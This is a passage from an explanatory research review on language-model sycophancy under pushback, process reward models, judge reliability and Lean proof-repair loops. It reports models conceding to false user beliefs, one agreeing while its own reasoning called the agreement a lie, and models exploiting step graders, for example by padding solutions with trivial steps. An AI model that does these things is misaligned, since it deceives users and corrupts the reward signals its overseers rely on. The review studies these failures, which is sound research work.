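Abbasloo and Cheng also had three frontier models judge 121 cases in which an untrained model gave up a right answer. The judges were not told which answer was correct. They classified every case as one in which the model had conceded without valid pushback or merely restated the challenge.

How readily a model changes its answer also depends on the form of the challenge. Of the four models Qu and colleagues tested, Gemma 2 9B was the least likely to change its answers. It abandoned 18.4% of its correct answers when six peers gave a wrong one, and corrected only 5.0% of its wrong answers when six peers gave the right one. Those peers only stated an answer, whereas Abbasloo and Cheng's challengers argued for theirs. The two studies also used different questions, but the contrast suggests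 that a model can keep its answer against a unanimous vote and still change it in response to almost any argument.

### Training a model to argue with itself

Abbasloo and Cheng's training method, *Self-Disagreement*, uses one model in two roles:

1. The model answers the question.
2. In a separate context, the same model argues against that answer, even if it looks right. It does not see the correct answer, and it earns no reward for this step.
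3. Back in its first role, the model reads the objection and rules on whether the objection's answer is correct.
4. It then gives a final answer.

A program compares the answers with the known one. The model earns 1 point for a right first answer, 1 for a right final answer and 0.4 for a right ruling. It loses 0.5 for *capitulation*, which means giving up a right answer, and 0.5 for *stubbornness*, which means ending on a wrong answer after a correct objection. A right final answer counts double if the first answer and the objection were both wrong. Leaving out small penalties for bad formatting, and assuming that the ruling agrees with the final answer, the totals are:

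| First answer | Objection's answer | Good decision | Bad decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 2.4 (hold) | 0.5 (give in) |
| Wrong | Right | 1.4 (yield) | −0.5 (refuse) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2.4 (find a new answer) | 0 (accept) or 0.4 (refuse) |

The model loses 1.9 points whether it wrongly gives in to a challenge or wrongly refuses to change its answer. If training penalised only giving in, a wrong refusal would lose just 1.4 points, which would push the model towards never changing its answer. A wrong first answer followed by a correction also never scores higher than two right answers, which avoids a weakness of SCoRe's progress bonus.

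Training used reinforcement learning on 476 questions that the untrained model solved between 5% and 60% of the time. Abbasloo and Cheng then tested the models on nine public benchmarks, scoring the first answer and the answer given after the model's own objection:

| Average accuracy (%) | Qwen3-8B, first | Qwen3-8B, after objection | Gemma 2 9B, first | Gemma 2 9B, after objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
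| No further training | 53.3 | 50.0 | 27.0 | 19.9 |
| Trained for accuracy alone | 54.1 | 50.1 | 37.0 | 23.1 |
| SCoRe | 55.3 | 53.2 | 32.9 | 31.5 |
| Self-Disagreement | 55.6 | 55.9 | 36.9 | 37.8 |

More computation when answering helped the untrained models less. A vote among 64 answers gave 52.2% for Qwen and 23.1% for Gemma, and one more review of the answer gave 50.1% and 18.2%. The 64 answers were written after the objection, so the vote doesn't show how well 64 independent first answers would have done.

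Self-Disagreement mainly helps models keep right answers. Even after training, the exchange raised accuracy over the first answer by only 0.3 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Gemma. Training made Qwen better at choosing between two answers, but hardly better at finding the right answer when the first answer and the challenge were both wrong. In those cases, its success rate on the disagreement probe rose from 3.5% to 4.3%.

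### Better judgement or more stubbornness?

Training reversed the balance between holding and yielding on the probe. The last column shows the score each model would have had if it had ignored every challenge:

| Disagreement probe (%) | Held when right | Yielded when wrong | Final accuracy | Accuracy if it never changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 53.3 | 84.1 | 63.5 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 88.9 | 53.3 | 75.8 | 72.9 |
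| Gemma 2 9B, before | 25.1 | 93.2 | 52.1 | 40.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, after | 89.5 | 55.4 | 67.4 | 58.4 |

The trained models failed to benefit from almost half of the correct challenges. Qwen's accuracy still rose by 12 points, partly because it faced about three times as many incorrect challenges to correct answers as correct challenges to incorrect answers. The average of its two rates rose only from 68.7% to 71.1%. If users were right more often than these challengers, the same change in behaviour would improve accuracy less.

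However, the trained models were also better at choosing which answers to keep, which accounts for some of the gain. When the trained and untrained models received the same first answers and the same challenges, training raised the average of the two rates by 5.1 points for Qwen and 17.2 for Gemma. On the nine benchmarks, Abbasloo and Cheng also adjusted the untrained models' output probabilities until those models changed their answers as rarely as the trained ones. The trained models' average was still 7 to 18 points higher.

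Variations on the method show which parts mattered:

- Rewarding the answer given after the objection was essential. Untrained Qwen gave up a right answer on 10.3% of all questions when it faced its own objection. This fell to 1.0% with the full method, but rose to 14.0% when training included the exchange and rewarded only the first answer.
- The objection had to have content. Replacing it with a fixed, vague complaint cut the gain on the nine benchmarks from 5.9 points to 2.7.
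- A stronger opponent did not help. Objections from the larger Qwen3-14B produced a gain of 5.1 points.
- Quadrupling the penalty for stubbornness made Qwen yield correctly 6.5 points more often and hold correctly 5.3 points less often. The penalties therefore set how readily the model changes its answer, without clearly improving its judgement.

Other attempts to make models hold firm have met the same trade-off. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep its correct answers under pressure. On a fact-checking test, its rate of giving in fell by 32.9 percentage points, but the share of wrong answers it corrected after reading a reference note also fell, by 53.7 points. Training for both goals at once reduced the trade-off but did not remove it.

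Prompts don't help a model both keep its right answers and accept corrections unless they give it a way to check. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, tried six methods on 23 open models facing unanimous peers. With the strongest earlier method, models kept their right answers on MMLU 7.9 points more often but accepted corrections 15.3 points less often. The exception was asking the model to reason before answering. On subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can work out the answer, this led models to keep right answers 7.2 points more often and accept corrections 9.6 points more often. It improved neither on subjects that depend on recall.

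### Is this ability separate from accuracy?

Abbasloo and Cheng argue that judging a challenge is a separate skill from answering accurately, although it depends on having a right answer to start from. The best evidence comes from their Gemma models. Accuracy training and Self-Disagreement produced almost the same accuracy on first answers, at 37.0% and 36.9%. After an objection, the accuracy-trained model fell to 23.1%, while the Self-Disagreement model rose to 37.8%. Qwen's first-answer accuracy improved from 67.6% to 71.4% during accuracy training, but the share of right answers it gave up when challenged also rose, from 31.8% to 38.9%.

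Comparisons between models give more mixed results. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed seven models an argument for a wrong option after each had answered an MMLU question correctly. The models changed between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers, a range too wide for accuracy alone to explain. Larger Qwen models changed their answers less often than smaller ones, but Llama 3.3 70B did so nearly twice as often as a Qwen model about an eighth its size.

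In Hussain and Nielbo's larger group, more accurate models gave in to wrong peers less often. The correlation was −0.64 on MMLU, so accuracy accounts for about 41% of the variation in how often models gave in. Model size had no clear effect. The correlation was nearly as strong among answers that had already survived one wrong peer, a restriction that should remove many lucky guesses because models give those up easily. More accurate models also tended to accept fewer correct answers from peers, so part of the pattern may be a general tendency to keep their answers.

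The link was much stronger between subjects, at −0.92, with models holding firm more often on subjects where they were more accurate. Accuracy and holding firm therefore go together when a model has the knowledge to check the challenge, but raising its accuracy by a few points doesn't teach it to make that check. What Abbasloo and Cheng's training changed can fairly be called separate from accuracy, but not unrelated to it.

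### Larger and newer models

Abbasloo and Cheng ran their full comparison only on models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. They also applied the method to four other models, the largest of which, Qwen3-14B, has 14 billion. Before training, Qwen3-14B abandoned a correct answer on only 1.8% of questions after raising its own objection, so stronger models may have less to gain. Every question had a reference answer, which the method needs to calculate its rewards. It therefore offers no direct way to train judgement about matters such as a disputed policy or a piece of writing.

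Tests show that some frontier models still give in easily to false challenges, but few of these tests also measure whether models accept valid corrections. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) measures both, using questions about images. After adjustment for changes that happened without any challenge, the rate of giving in to a false claim ranged from 6 to 73 percentage points across models. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave in least but also accepted the fewest corrections. Grok 4.6 gave in about as rarely and accepted substantially more corrections, so it was better at distinguishing valid corrections from false claims.

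In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) studied what models do before they change an answer, using an arithmetic task in which the model must decide whether a number passes a threshold after many rounds of calculation. When a user said fairly confidently that the answer was wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones. Under most kinds of polite pressure, the share of its replies with visible calculations rose from 15% to at least 70%, and most of those replies ended on the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any work, and gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. Counting changed answers alone would not distinguish these two behaviours.

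Longer arguments do more harm. In Tang, Wei and colleagues' *SPINE* (2026), a language model played a user who believed something false and kept finding new ways to argue for it, for up to 25 turns. The table gives the share of 100 questions on which each model ended up asserting the false belief as its own:

| Model | Within 5 turns (%) | Within 25 turns (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 |
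| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 |

These figures include 2 to 8 questions per model on which the first reply did not give the correct position. The user was never right, so the test can't show whether the models that held their positions more often would also have rejected a valid correction.

A model can give in without being persuaded. Where Tang and colleagues could read the reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but at turn 12 it agreed with the user while calling agreement a lie in its reasoning. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) found the same pattern in multiple-choice questions, where strong reasoning models often kept a correct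 chain of thought through eight turns of pressure but still gave the wrong final answer.

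## What is gained by grading each step of the reasoning?

Models can also reach a right answer through wrong steps. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts look for the first error in twelve open models' solutions to mathematics problems. Among solutions with a right final answer, 3.5% contained an error on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. The experts counted missing justifications as errors, as well as false statements.

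An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer, so it can reinforce bad steps and discourage good ones. In the pencil example, a model whose two mistakes cancel out gets the full reward. A model that correctly multiplies to get 96 but then miscalculates 96 − 15 as 71 gets nothing, and training makes both of its steps less likely. A *process reward* scores each intermediate step, so the correct multiplication would get credit and the subtraction error would not.

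A simple program can compare final answers, but grading steps written in ordinary language takes a person or a trained model. A *step grader*, which researchers call a process reward model, is a model trained to grade each step. An *outcome grader* is a model trained to predict whether a whole solution is right.

### One score from many steps

A step grader estimates the probability q that each step is right, given the question and the earlier steps. To choose among several solutions, software has to combine these estimates into one score per solution, usually by taking their product or their minimum:

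product = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T

minimum = the smallest of q₁, q₂, …, q_T

If the estimates for four steps are 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9, their product is 0.22 and their minimum is 0.3. Both scores are low because of the third step. The product is meant to estimate the probability that every step is right, but it favours short solutions. With an estimate of 0.95 for every step, the product is 0.77 for a five-step solution and 0.36 for a twenty-step one, while the minimum is 0.95 for both.

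### Step labels from people

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison of process and outcome feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter model. One version of the model learned from process feedback by imitating solutions written by people, while another learned from outcome feedback by training on its own solutions that ended in the right answer. Each version then wrote 96 solutions per problem, and a vote or a grader chose among them. To train the step grader, people marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions.

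| Model learned from | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers (%) | Right answers with a wrong step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own right answers | Vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human solutions | Vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Its own right answers | Outcome grader | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human solutions | Outcome grader | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human solutions | Step grader | 14.1 | 3.5 |

Feedback on the process made little difference to the final answers but led to fewer wrong steps. The figures for wrong steps are rough because the raters often disagreed. One such figure, 19.8%, would be 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% if one rater was enough.

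The step grader was barely better than the outcome grader, perhaps because the outcome grader had also learned to judge steps. The outcome grader's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier to learn than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold where wrong steps often lead to right answers, and Zheng and colleagues' figures suggest that hard mathematics is such a case.

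*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4, the harder MATH problems and far more labels. People labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first negative one. Most of the solutions they saw had a wrong final answer but a high rating from the current grading model, which meant the model had misjudged at least one step. The researchers estimate that this selection makes the labels 2.6 times as efficient.

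The model then wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the step grader picked one solution per problem. Its choice was right 78.2% of the time when it ranked solutions by the product of their step scores, and 77.6% when it used the minimum. The outcome grader did slightly better than a majority vote, and the step grader did clearly better than both. On 234 questions from newer science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the step grader scored 72.9%, the outcome grader 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%. All three methods chose from the same solutions, so the step grader's advantage did not come from extra attempts. It could recognise a right answer that the majority had missed, but it did not correct any solutions.

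The two graders were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. They used the large step grader in place of human labellers and trained small graders on identical solutions with three kinds of label. Labels for each step worked best, followed by the large grader's verdict on the whole solution and then a check of the final answer. Step grading therefore seems to help both by showing where a mistake is and by not treating a solution as good when it reaches the right answer by luck.

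### Step labels from counting successes

Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with sampling:

1. Cut a solution after the step to be labelled.
2. Have a model write eight continuations from there.
3. Compare their final answers with the known one.
4. Label the step with the share of continuations that succeed (a *soft label*), or with 1 if any succeeds and 0 if none does (a *hard label*).

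Suppose that 6 of 8 continuations succeed from just before a step, but only 1 of 8 succeeds from just after it. The estimated chance of success falls from 0.75 to 0.125, so the step probably contains a mistake. For example, the step might be "12 × 8 = 86", where seven continuations reach the wrong answer, 71, and one corrects the error. The soft label for this step is 0.125, but the hard label is 1 because one continuation succeeded, which trains the grader to mark the step as correct.

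The count misleads because it measures the chance of finishing successfully from a step rather than whether the step is correct. A wrong step can get a good label if the continuing model repairs the mistake or makes a second one that cancels it, and a right step can get a bad label if the rest of the problem is too hard. The label also depends on chance. If each of eight continuations has a 1 in 8 chance of success, all eight fail 34% of the time. The hard label would then reject the step 34% of the time and accept it 66% of the time, whether or not the step is correct.

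More continuations give a better estimate of the chance of success, but they also give the model more opportunities to recover from a wrong step. Wang and colleagues compared the hard labels with their own judgement of 160 GSM8K steps. The labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and less accurate with more. Sampling continuations from every step is also slow, and a grader needs only the first wrong step. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes OmegaPRM, which tests the middle of the solution and then repeats this in the half that should contain the error. For a 16-step solution, this takes about four tests instead of 16.

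Wang and colleagues' step grader did modestly better than a vote. With 256 solutions per MATH problem from a DeepSeek model, the step grader scored 47.0%, compared with 45.4% for the vote and 45.3% for an outcome grader. Weighting the votes by the step grader's scores raised the result to 48.1%.

### Locating errors and choosing answers are different skills

Alibaba's Qwen team compared the sources of labels directly. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained graders with 7 billion parameters and tested them in two ways. In one test, the grader chose among eight solutions. The other was ProcessBench, which requires a grader to name the first wrong step or declare the whole solution right. If a is the accuracy on solutions with an error and b the accuracy on solutions without one, the ProcessBench score is

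F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A grader that approved everything would have b = 100% and a = 0, and so would score zero.

| Source of step labels | Labelled solutions | Right choice among eight (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting successes | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| A judge model | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| None (a vote) | – | 66.2 | – |

Human labels were the best for locating errors and the worst for choosing answers, although the differences in choosing were small. All three graders chose slightly worse than a vote. A test that scores only the chosen answer gives no credit for rejecting a correct answer reached through faulty steps, so it can favour graders that miss such faults. Four published graders gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, which suggests that they were largely grading the answer.

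Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the success counts and a judge model placed the error at the same point, about 40% of the data in their first trial. A grader trained on a larger set filtered this way chose correct answers 67.6% of the time and scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. A 72-billion-parameter version reached 69.3% and 78.3. The team's outcome grader of the same size reached 68.9% but scored only 38.9 on ProcessBench. At this size, grading each step added 0.4 points to the accuracy of the chosen answers and doubled the score for locating errors.

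The best way to combine the step scores also depends on where the labels came from. For graders trained on success counts, the last step's score worked better than the product or the minimum, because each count already predicts how the solution will end. For graders trained on labels from people or a judge model, the product and the minimum worked better.

### Step scores as a training reward

*Math-Shepherd* also used its grader as a reward in reinforcement learning. Step scores raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, while an outcome grader raised it to 31.3%. But the outcome grader was a trained model, so the experiment doesn't show whether step scores work better than checking the final answer directly against the known one.

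The step grader also became less useful as the model improved. Before this training, choosing solutions by their step scores gave 37.3% accuracy on 500 MATH problems, and voting gave 35.1%. Afterwards, step scores gave 41.1% and voting 42.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original grader was not good enough to grade the stronger model's solutions.

DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 gives three reasons for training without a step grader. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is right is also hard, since automatic labels are unreliable and human ones don't scale. The trained model also learns to exploit the grader, and retraining the grader to prevent this takes more resources and complicates the process. DeepSeek still considered step graders useful for choosing among finished answers.

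A model exploits a grader when it earns higher scores without reasoning better. *VeriGate* (2026) attributes this to systematic quirks that the grader picks up from imperfect labels. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model rewarded for plausible steps may become more convincing and less reliable.

A model can also exploit the way step scores are combined. Suppose the reward is the sum of the step scores, and a solution has five necessary steps that score 0.9 each, or 4.5 in total. Adding ten trivial but true statements that score 0.99 each would raise the total to 14.4. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* instead gives the reward for a step as log q, where q is the step's score. Since log q is never positive, extra steps can't raise the total, but a model could then gain by packing a long argument into a few steps.

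Later methods try to limit the damage in different ways:

- **Updating the grader.** PRIME, which *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes, derives step rewards from outcome labels and keeps training the grader on the model's new solutions. This avoids step labels, but the rewards may not identify the wrong steps. Two graders that PRIME's developers built on the same principle scored only about 31 on ProcessBench in Zhang and colleagues' tests.
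- **Rewarding only the overall verdict.** In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the grader labels every step and then judges the whole solution, and only that last judgement earns a reward. The idea is that the grader will label steps accurately if doing so helps it predict the outcome, much as Uesato and colleagues' outcome grader did.
- **Filtering instead of rewarding.** *Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses step scores to select which solutions the model trains on. Selecting by the mean score worked better than selecting by the minimum, which one badly graded step can ruin, or by the sum, which favours long solutions.
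- **Using the grader only to find the error.** *Recycling Failures* (2026) has a step grader locate the mistake in a failed solution and builds a training example from it.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that any learned step grader brings back the weakness that exact answer checks had removed, so it uses a program to check the steps instead.

### Can models find the wrong step?

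Locating the first wrong step is useful even without a reward, because it shows a model where to backtrack to. Gladys Tyen and colleagues introduced BIG-Bench Mistake in 2024 to test this ability. It contains chains of thought for five kinds of puzzle, and the model must name the first wrong step. Von Recum and colleagues compared GPT-4 with later models:

| Errors located (%) | Closing brackets | Logical deduction | Arithmetic | Tracking swapped objects | Sorting words |
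|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 17.1 | 40.7 | 44.0 | 62.3 | 35.0 |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 35.8 | 25.0 | 78.3 | 86.8 | 29.2 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 42.4 | 31.4 | 89.4 | 86.3 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3 30B, instruct version | 15.2 | 57.2 | 76.0 | 82.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking version | 38.1 | 76.8 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 50.8 |
| QwQ 32B | 66.7 | 66.9 | 90.3 | 94.6 | 53.2 |
| o3 | 88.7 | 82.7 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 64.3 |

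OpenAI's reasoning model o3 averaged 84% over the five tasks, about twice GPT-4's 40%. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that reasoning models have begun to develop the ability to monitor their own reasoning. The table supports a more limited conclusion, because reasoning training can't explain all of the progress since GPT-4. Both R1-distilled models did worse than GPT-4 on logical deduction and word sorting. The two Qwen3 models, only one of which writes a long chain of thought, scored almost the same on arithmetic and object tracking. The benchmark also supplies the faulty chains, so it doesn't test whether a model detects errors while it is writing.

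ProcessBench shows similar progress on mathematics. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o scored 61.9, while o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 87.9, higher than any of the trained step graders. Small models can partly do the task. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), Qwen2.5 7B located the error in 52% of faulty GSM8K solutions and 33% of faulty Omni-MATH solutions, while guessing from position alone reached about 19% and 23%. Among trained graders, good labels still seem to matter more than newer training methods. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) improved on its own supervised baseline, but Qwen's grader from January 2025, which had much more step supervision, had the best overall score.

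ProcessBench probably makes the task look more clear-cut than it is, since the experts often disagreed. The first three experts agreed on the error in only 47.8% of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions that stayed in the benchmark. Zheng and colleagues then asked up to two more experts, and discarded about 30% of all solutions because no three experts agreed.

Newer tests use records of agents' runs, where errors are harder to locate. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash judged 81.6% of individual steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of cases. One early mistake can make many later steps wrong, so a model may detect that a run has failed but not find the cause. In *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 identified the decisive mistake in 45% of failed runs, compared with 21% for the best method that used only the structure of the run. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 also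 missed it in about half of the runs. The judges received at most 1,500 characters of each step, which may have hidden some of the evidence.

Later steps can expose an earlier mistake, so *GPRM* (2026) grades each step partly by whether the later steps make reasonable use of it. The disadvantage is that the grader can't score a step until the solution is complete, so a search has to finish every candidate before choosing among its first steps.

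### Does a judge check the steps or the answer?

Some researchers use a judge model to exclude lucky answers from test scores. The usual score, Pass@k, estimates the chance that at least one of k solutions has the right answer. If c of n sampled solutions are right,

Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k solutions from n. CoT-Pass@k uses the same formula but counts a solution in c only if a judge also approves its reasoning. With four solutions, two of them right, Pass@2 is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. If the judge rejects the reasoning of one of the two, CoT-Pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

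In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested whether such judges notice bad reasoning. They took 720 correct solutions to problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese and damaged each in four ways. Three open models then judged every version three times, and the majority verdict counted. The metric's designers used R1-distilled Qwen3 8B as their judge.

| Solutions approved (%) | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 35B | R1-distilled Qwen3 8B |
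|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93 | 98 | 90 |
| One number changed mid-chain, answer right | 93 | 98 | 92 |
| Last quarter deleted, answer right | about 85 | about 92 | about 87 |
| Only the final answer changed | 18 | 34 | 71 |
| Same wrong answer throughout the chain | 25 | 54 | 62 |

Changing a number in the reasoning had no measurable effect on any judge. The two larger judges rejected most solutions in which only the final answer was wrong, but they were more lenient when the wrong value also appeared throughout the reasoning. They apparently checked mainly whether the reasoning and the answer agreed. The smallest judge approved most wrong answers in either case.

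The changed number is the weaker part of this test because Taşaltı and colleagues did not check whether later steps used it, and a judge could reasonably treat an isolated wrong digit as a slip in an otherwise sound argument. The approvals in the last row are harder to justify. Those solutions contain more errors than the ones above them, yet the two larger judges approved more of them.

The audit also found that CoT-Pass@k now adds little to Pass@k. With 64 solutions per problem, the gap between the two scores averaged 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models but only 4.1 for the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. One reason is that a problem counts as solved if the judge approves one solution with the right answer, and newer models usually produce many such solutions. The Qwen3.6 judge approved 94.8% of the newer models' right answers, compared with 61.6% for the older models. The newer models may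 well reason better, but these approval rates can't establish that because the judge misses planted errors.

None of the audited judges was a frontier model. However, Taşaltı and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Sun and colleagues in which frontier judges found no flaws in up to half of the solutions that reached a valid answer through invalid reasoning. They also cite work by Mittal and Arike, who planted errors in solutions from Lightman and colleagues' dataset and found that judges were much better at detecting that a solution was wrong than at locating the error.

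## What does an exact checker add to revision?

The judges tested above were language models, and they often approved reasoning with planted errors. A proof checker is a simpler program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, so it rejects plausible but faulty arguments. Most recent work uses Lean, a language in which definitions, theorems and proofs are code that a compiler can check.

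### How the loop runs

Davis (2025), in *Gödel's Poetry*, gives the example of proving that the sum of two even numbers is even. The theorem can be stated in Lean like this, with `sorry` standing in for the missing proof:

```
theorem even_sum (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  sorry
```

A model and the checker then take turns:

1. The model replaces the placeholder with a series of commands, called tactics.
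2. Lean runs the tactics in order and keeps track of what remains to be proved. If nothing remains, it accepts the proof and the loop ends.
3. Otherwise, Lean returns a message with the place and the kind of error, such as an unknown theorem name or a goal that is still open.
4. The model reads the theorem, its failed proof and the message, writes a new proof and returns to step 2.

If m and n are even, then m = a + a and n = b + b for some numbers a and b. To prove that m + n is even, the model has to provide a number that equals m + n when added to itself. If it provides ab, Lean reports that m + n = ab + ab remains unproved, and the model can try a + b instead.

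For harder theorems, the model first writes a sketch that assumes several smaller results, called lemmas. Lean checks that the lemmas together imply the theorem, and the loop then tries to prove each one. If the model can't produce a valid sketch, Davis's system backtracks and splits an earlier goal differently.

In this loop, the checker rejects wrong proofs and gives the model feedback on what to fix. Because the loop stops at the first accepted proof, the error introduction rate e is zero, as it was with oracle labels.

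But a checker that rejects invalid proofs also helps fresh attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.05 and 32 attempts, that is 81%, and no vote is needed because the checker identifies the valid proof. Only repair uses the checker's error messages, so the fair comparison is between repairs and fresh attempts that go through the same checker.

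### Goedel-Prover-V2 with and without repair

Proof repair predates reasoning models. Baldur, a 2023 system by Emily First and colleagues, paired a model that wrote whole proofs with another that repaired failed ones. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, trained single models to do both, with a long chain of thought before each proof. Half of their reinforcement learning tasks were repairs.

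A problem counted as solved if Lean accepted at least one of 32 attempts. On MiniF2F, a set of 244 school-level competition problems, allowing two rounds of repair per attempt raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 88.1% to 90.4%. On PutnamBench, which has 644 problems from a hard university competition, the repair rounds raised the number solved from 43 to 57.

An attempt with repair could use 40,000 tokens and write three proofs, while one without could use 30,000 tokens and write one. The scores at larger budgets allow a fairer comparison. In this table, the token limit is the number of attempts times the limit for each:

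| MiniF2F | Token limit (millions) | 8B model (%) | 32B model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 attempts with repair | 1.3 | 86.7 | 90.4 |
| 64 fresh attempts | 1.9 | 86.1 | 89.8 |
| 128 fresh attempts | 3.8 | 86.5 | 90.5 |
| 1,024 attempts with repair | 41 | 89.3 | 92.6 |
| 2,048 fresh attempts | 61 | 88.5 | 92.0 |
| 4,096 fresh attempts | 123 | 89.3 | 92.2 |

Repair solved more problems than twice as many fresh attempts in all four comparisons, despite a lower token limit, and roughly matched four times as many attempts. The margins are only one or two problems, and actual token use may have been well below the limits. Repair was therefore somewhat more efficient than fresh attempts per token, but about equal per proof written.

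Longer repair chains gave a clearer advantage. With up to five revisions and a limit of 128,000 tokens per attempt, 32 attempts solved 92.7% of the problems, while 8,192 fresh attempts solved 92.2%. The combined token limit for the 32 attempts was about a sixtieth of that for the fresh attempts.

Lin and colleagues also asked the model to revise without showing it the error messages. This lowered the score significantly, so the gain did not come only from extra tries. However, the model had learned to repair proofs with error messages included, so some of the drop may have come from the unfamiliar prompt.

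### Dividing a fixed budget

*OProver* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests the trade-off by fixing the total number of proofs and varying how many belong to the same chain of repairs. For example, 256 proofs could be split into 16 chains of 16 rounds or 32 chains of 8. On four of five test sets, 16 rounds, the longest setting, worked best when the total was medium or large. On PutnamBench, 8 rounds worked better than 16, by 11.3% to 10.7%. The paper explains that when each chain has only a small chance of success, halving the number of chains lowers the success rate more than the extra repairs raise it.

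This budget counts proofs rather than tokens, and the model has to read the failed proof and the messages to make a repair. The extra reading doesn't accumulate, though, because the model sees only its latest attempt. The model also had extensive training in repair, so the best division of the budget might differ for another model.

The benefit depends on the model. In *LEAP*, which describes a system built at Google, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) compared 128 fresh attempts with a single attempt followed by up to 20 repairs, on 30 of the easier problems in a new olympiad test. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has no special training in Lean proofs, solved 6 problems with fresh attempts and 11 with repair. Goedel-Prover-V2, a specialised prover, solved 3 with fresh attempts and 2 with repair. Repair produced at most 21 proofs, so Gemini's gain can't come from more tries. Kung and colleagues suggest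 that using the checker's messages takes general skills, such as interpreting errors and keeping track of a long exchange, that a specialised prover may lack. Twenty rounds of repair is also far more than the two that Lin and colleagues normally used with Goedel-Prover-V2.

Much of what Gemini repaired was probably Lean code rather than mathematics. When Kung and colleagues gave it correct proofs in ordinary language to translate into Lean, it still solved only 6 of the 30 problems in 128 attempts. Its main difficulty was writing valid Lean, which is where error messages help most.

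The full LEAP system also splits theorems into lemmas and stores proved lemmas so that other branches of the search can reuse them. On the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, Gemini solved none in 128 one-shot attempts per problem, and LEAP solved all 12 in at most two runs each. This difference doesn't measure the value of repair alone. On the harder half of the olympiad test, LEAP solved 56.7% of the problems with shared lemmas and 40.0% without them.

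*MAGENTA* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates mathematical errors from errors in the Lean code. One model solves a problem stated in ordinary language, another writes the formal statement and a third writes the proof. When Lean rejects the proof, a judge model classifies the error. If the error is mathematical, the system returns the problem to the first model for a new solution. Otherwise, it only generates a new proof. In one problem, the first model derived π⁷ instead of π⁶, and the system sent it back to find the mistake after the proof failed.

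With a 7-billion-parameter model as the solver, this system solved all 30 problems of AIME 2026, compared with 29 for fresh attempts without feedback. It also solved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, while fresh attempts solved one. But the system may have used more compute, because it averaged 5.7 rounds of new mathematics with further proof repairs in between, while fresh attempts had only 8 to 16 tries per problem. Fresh attempts failed on one AIME problem because the first answer was wrong and every later try was a new proof of that answer, which could never succeed. A fairer comparison would have let them draw a new answer too.

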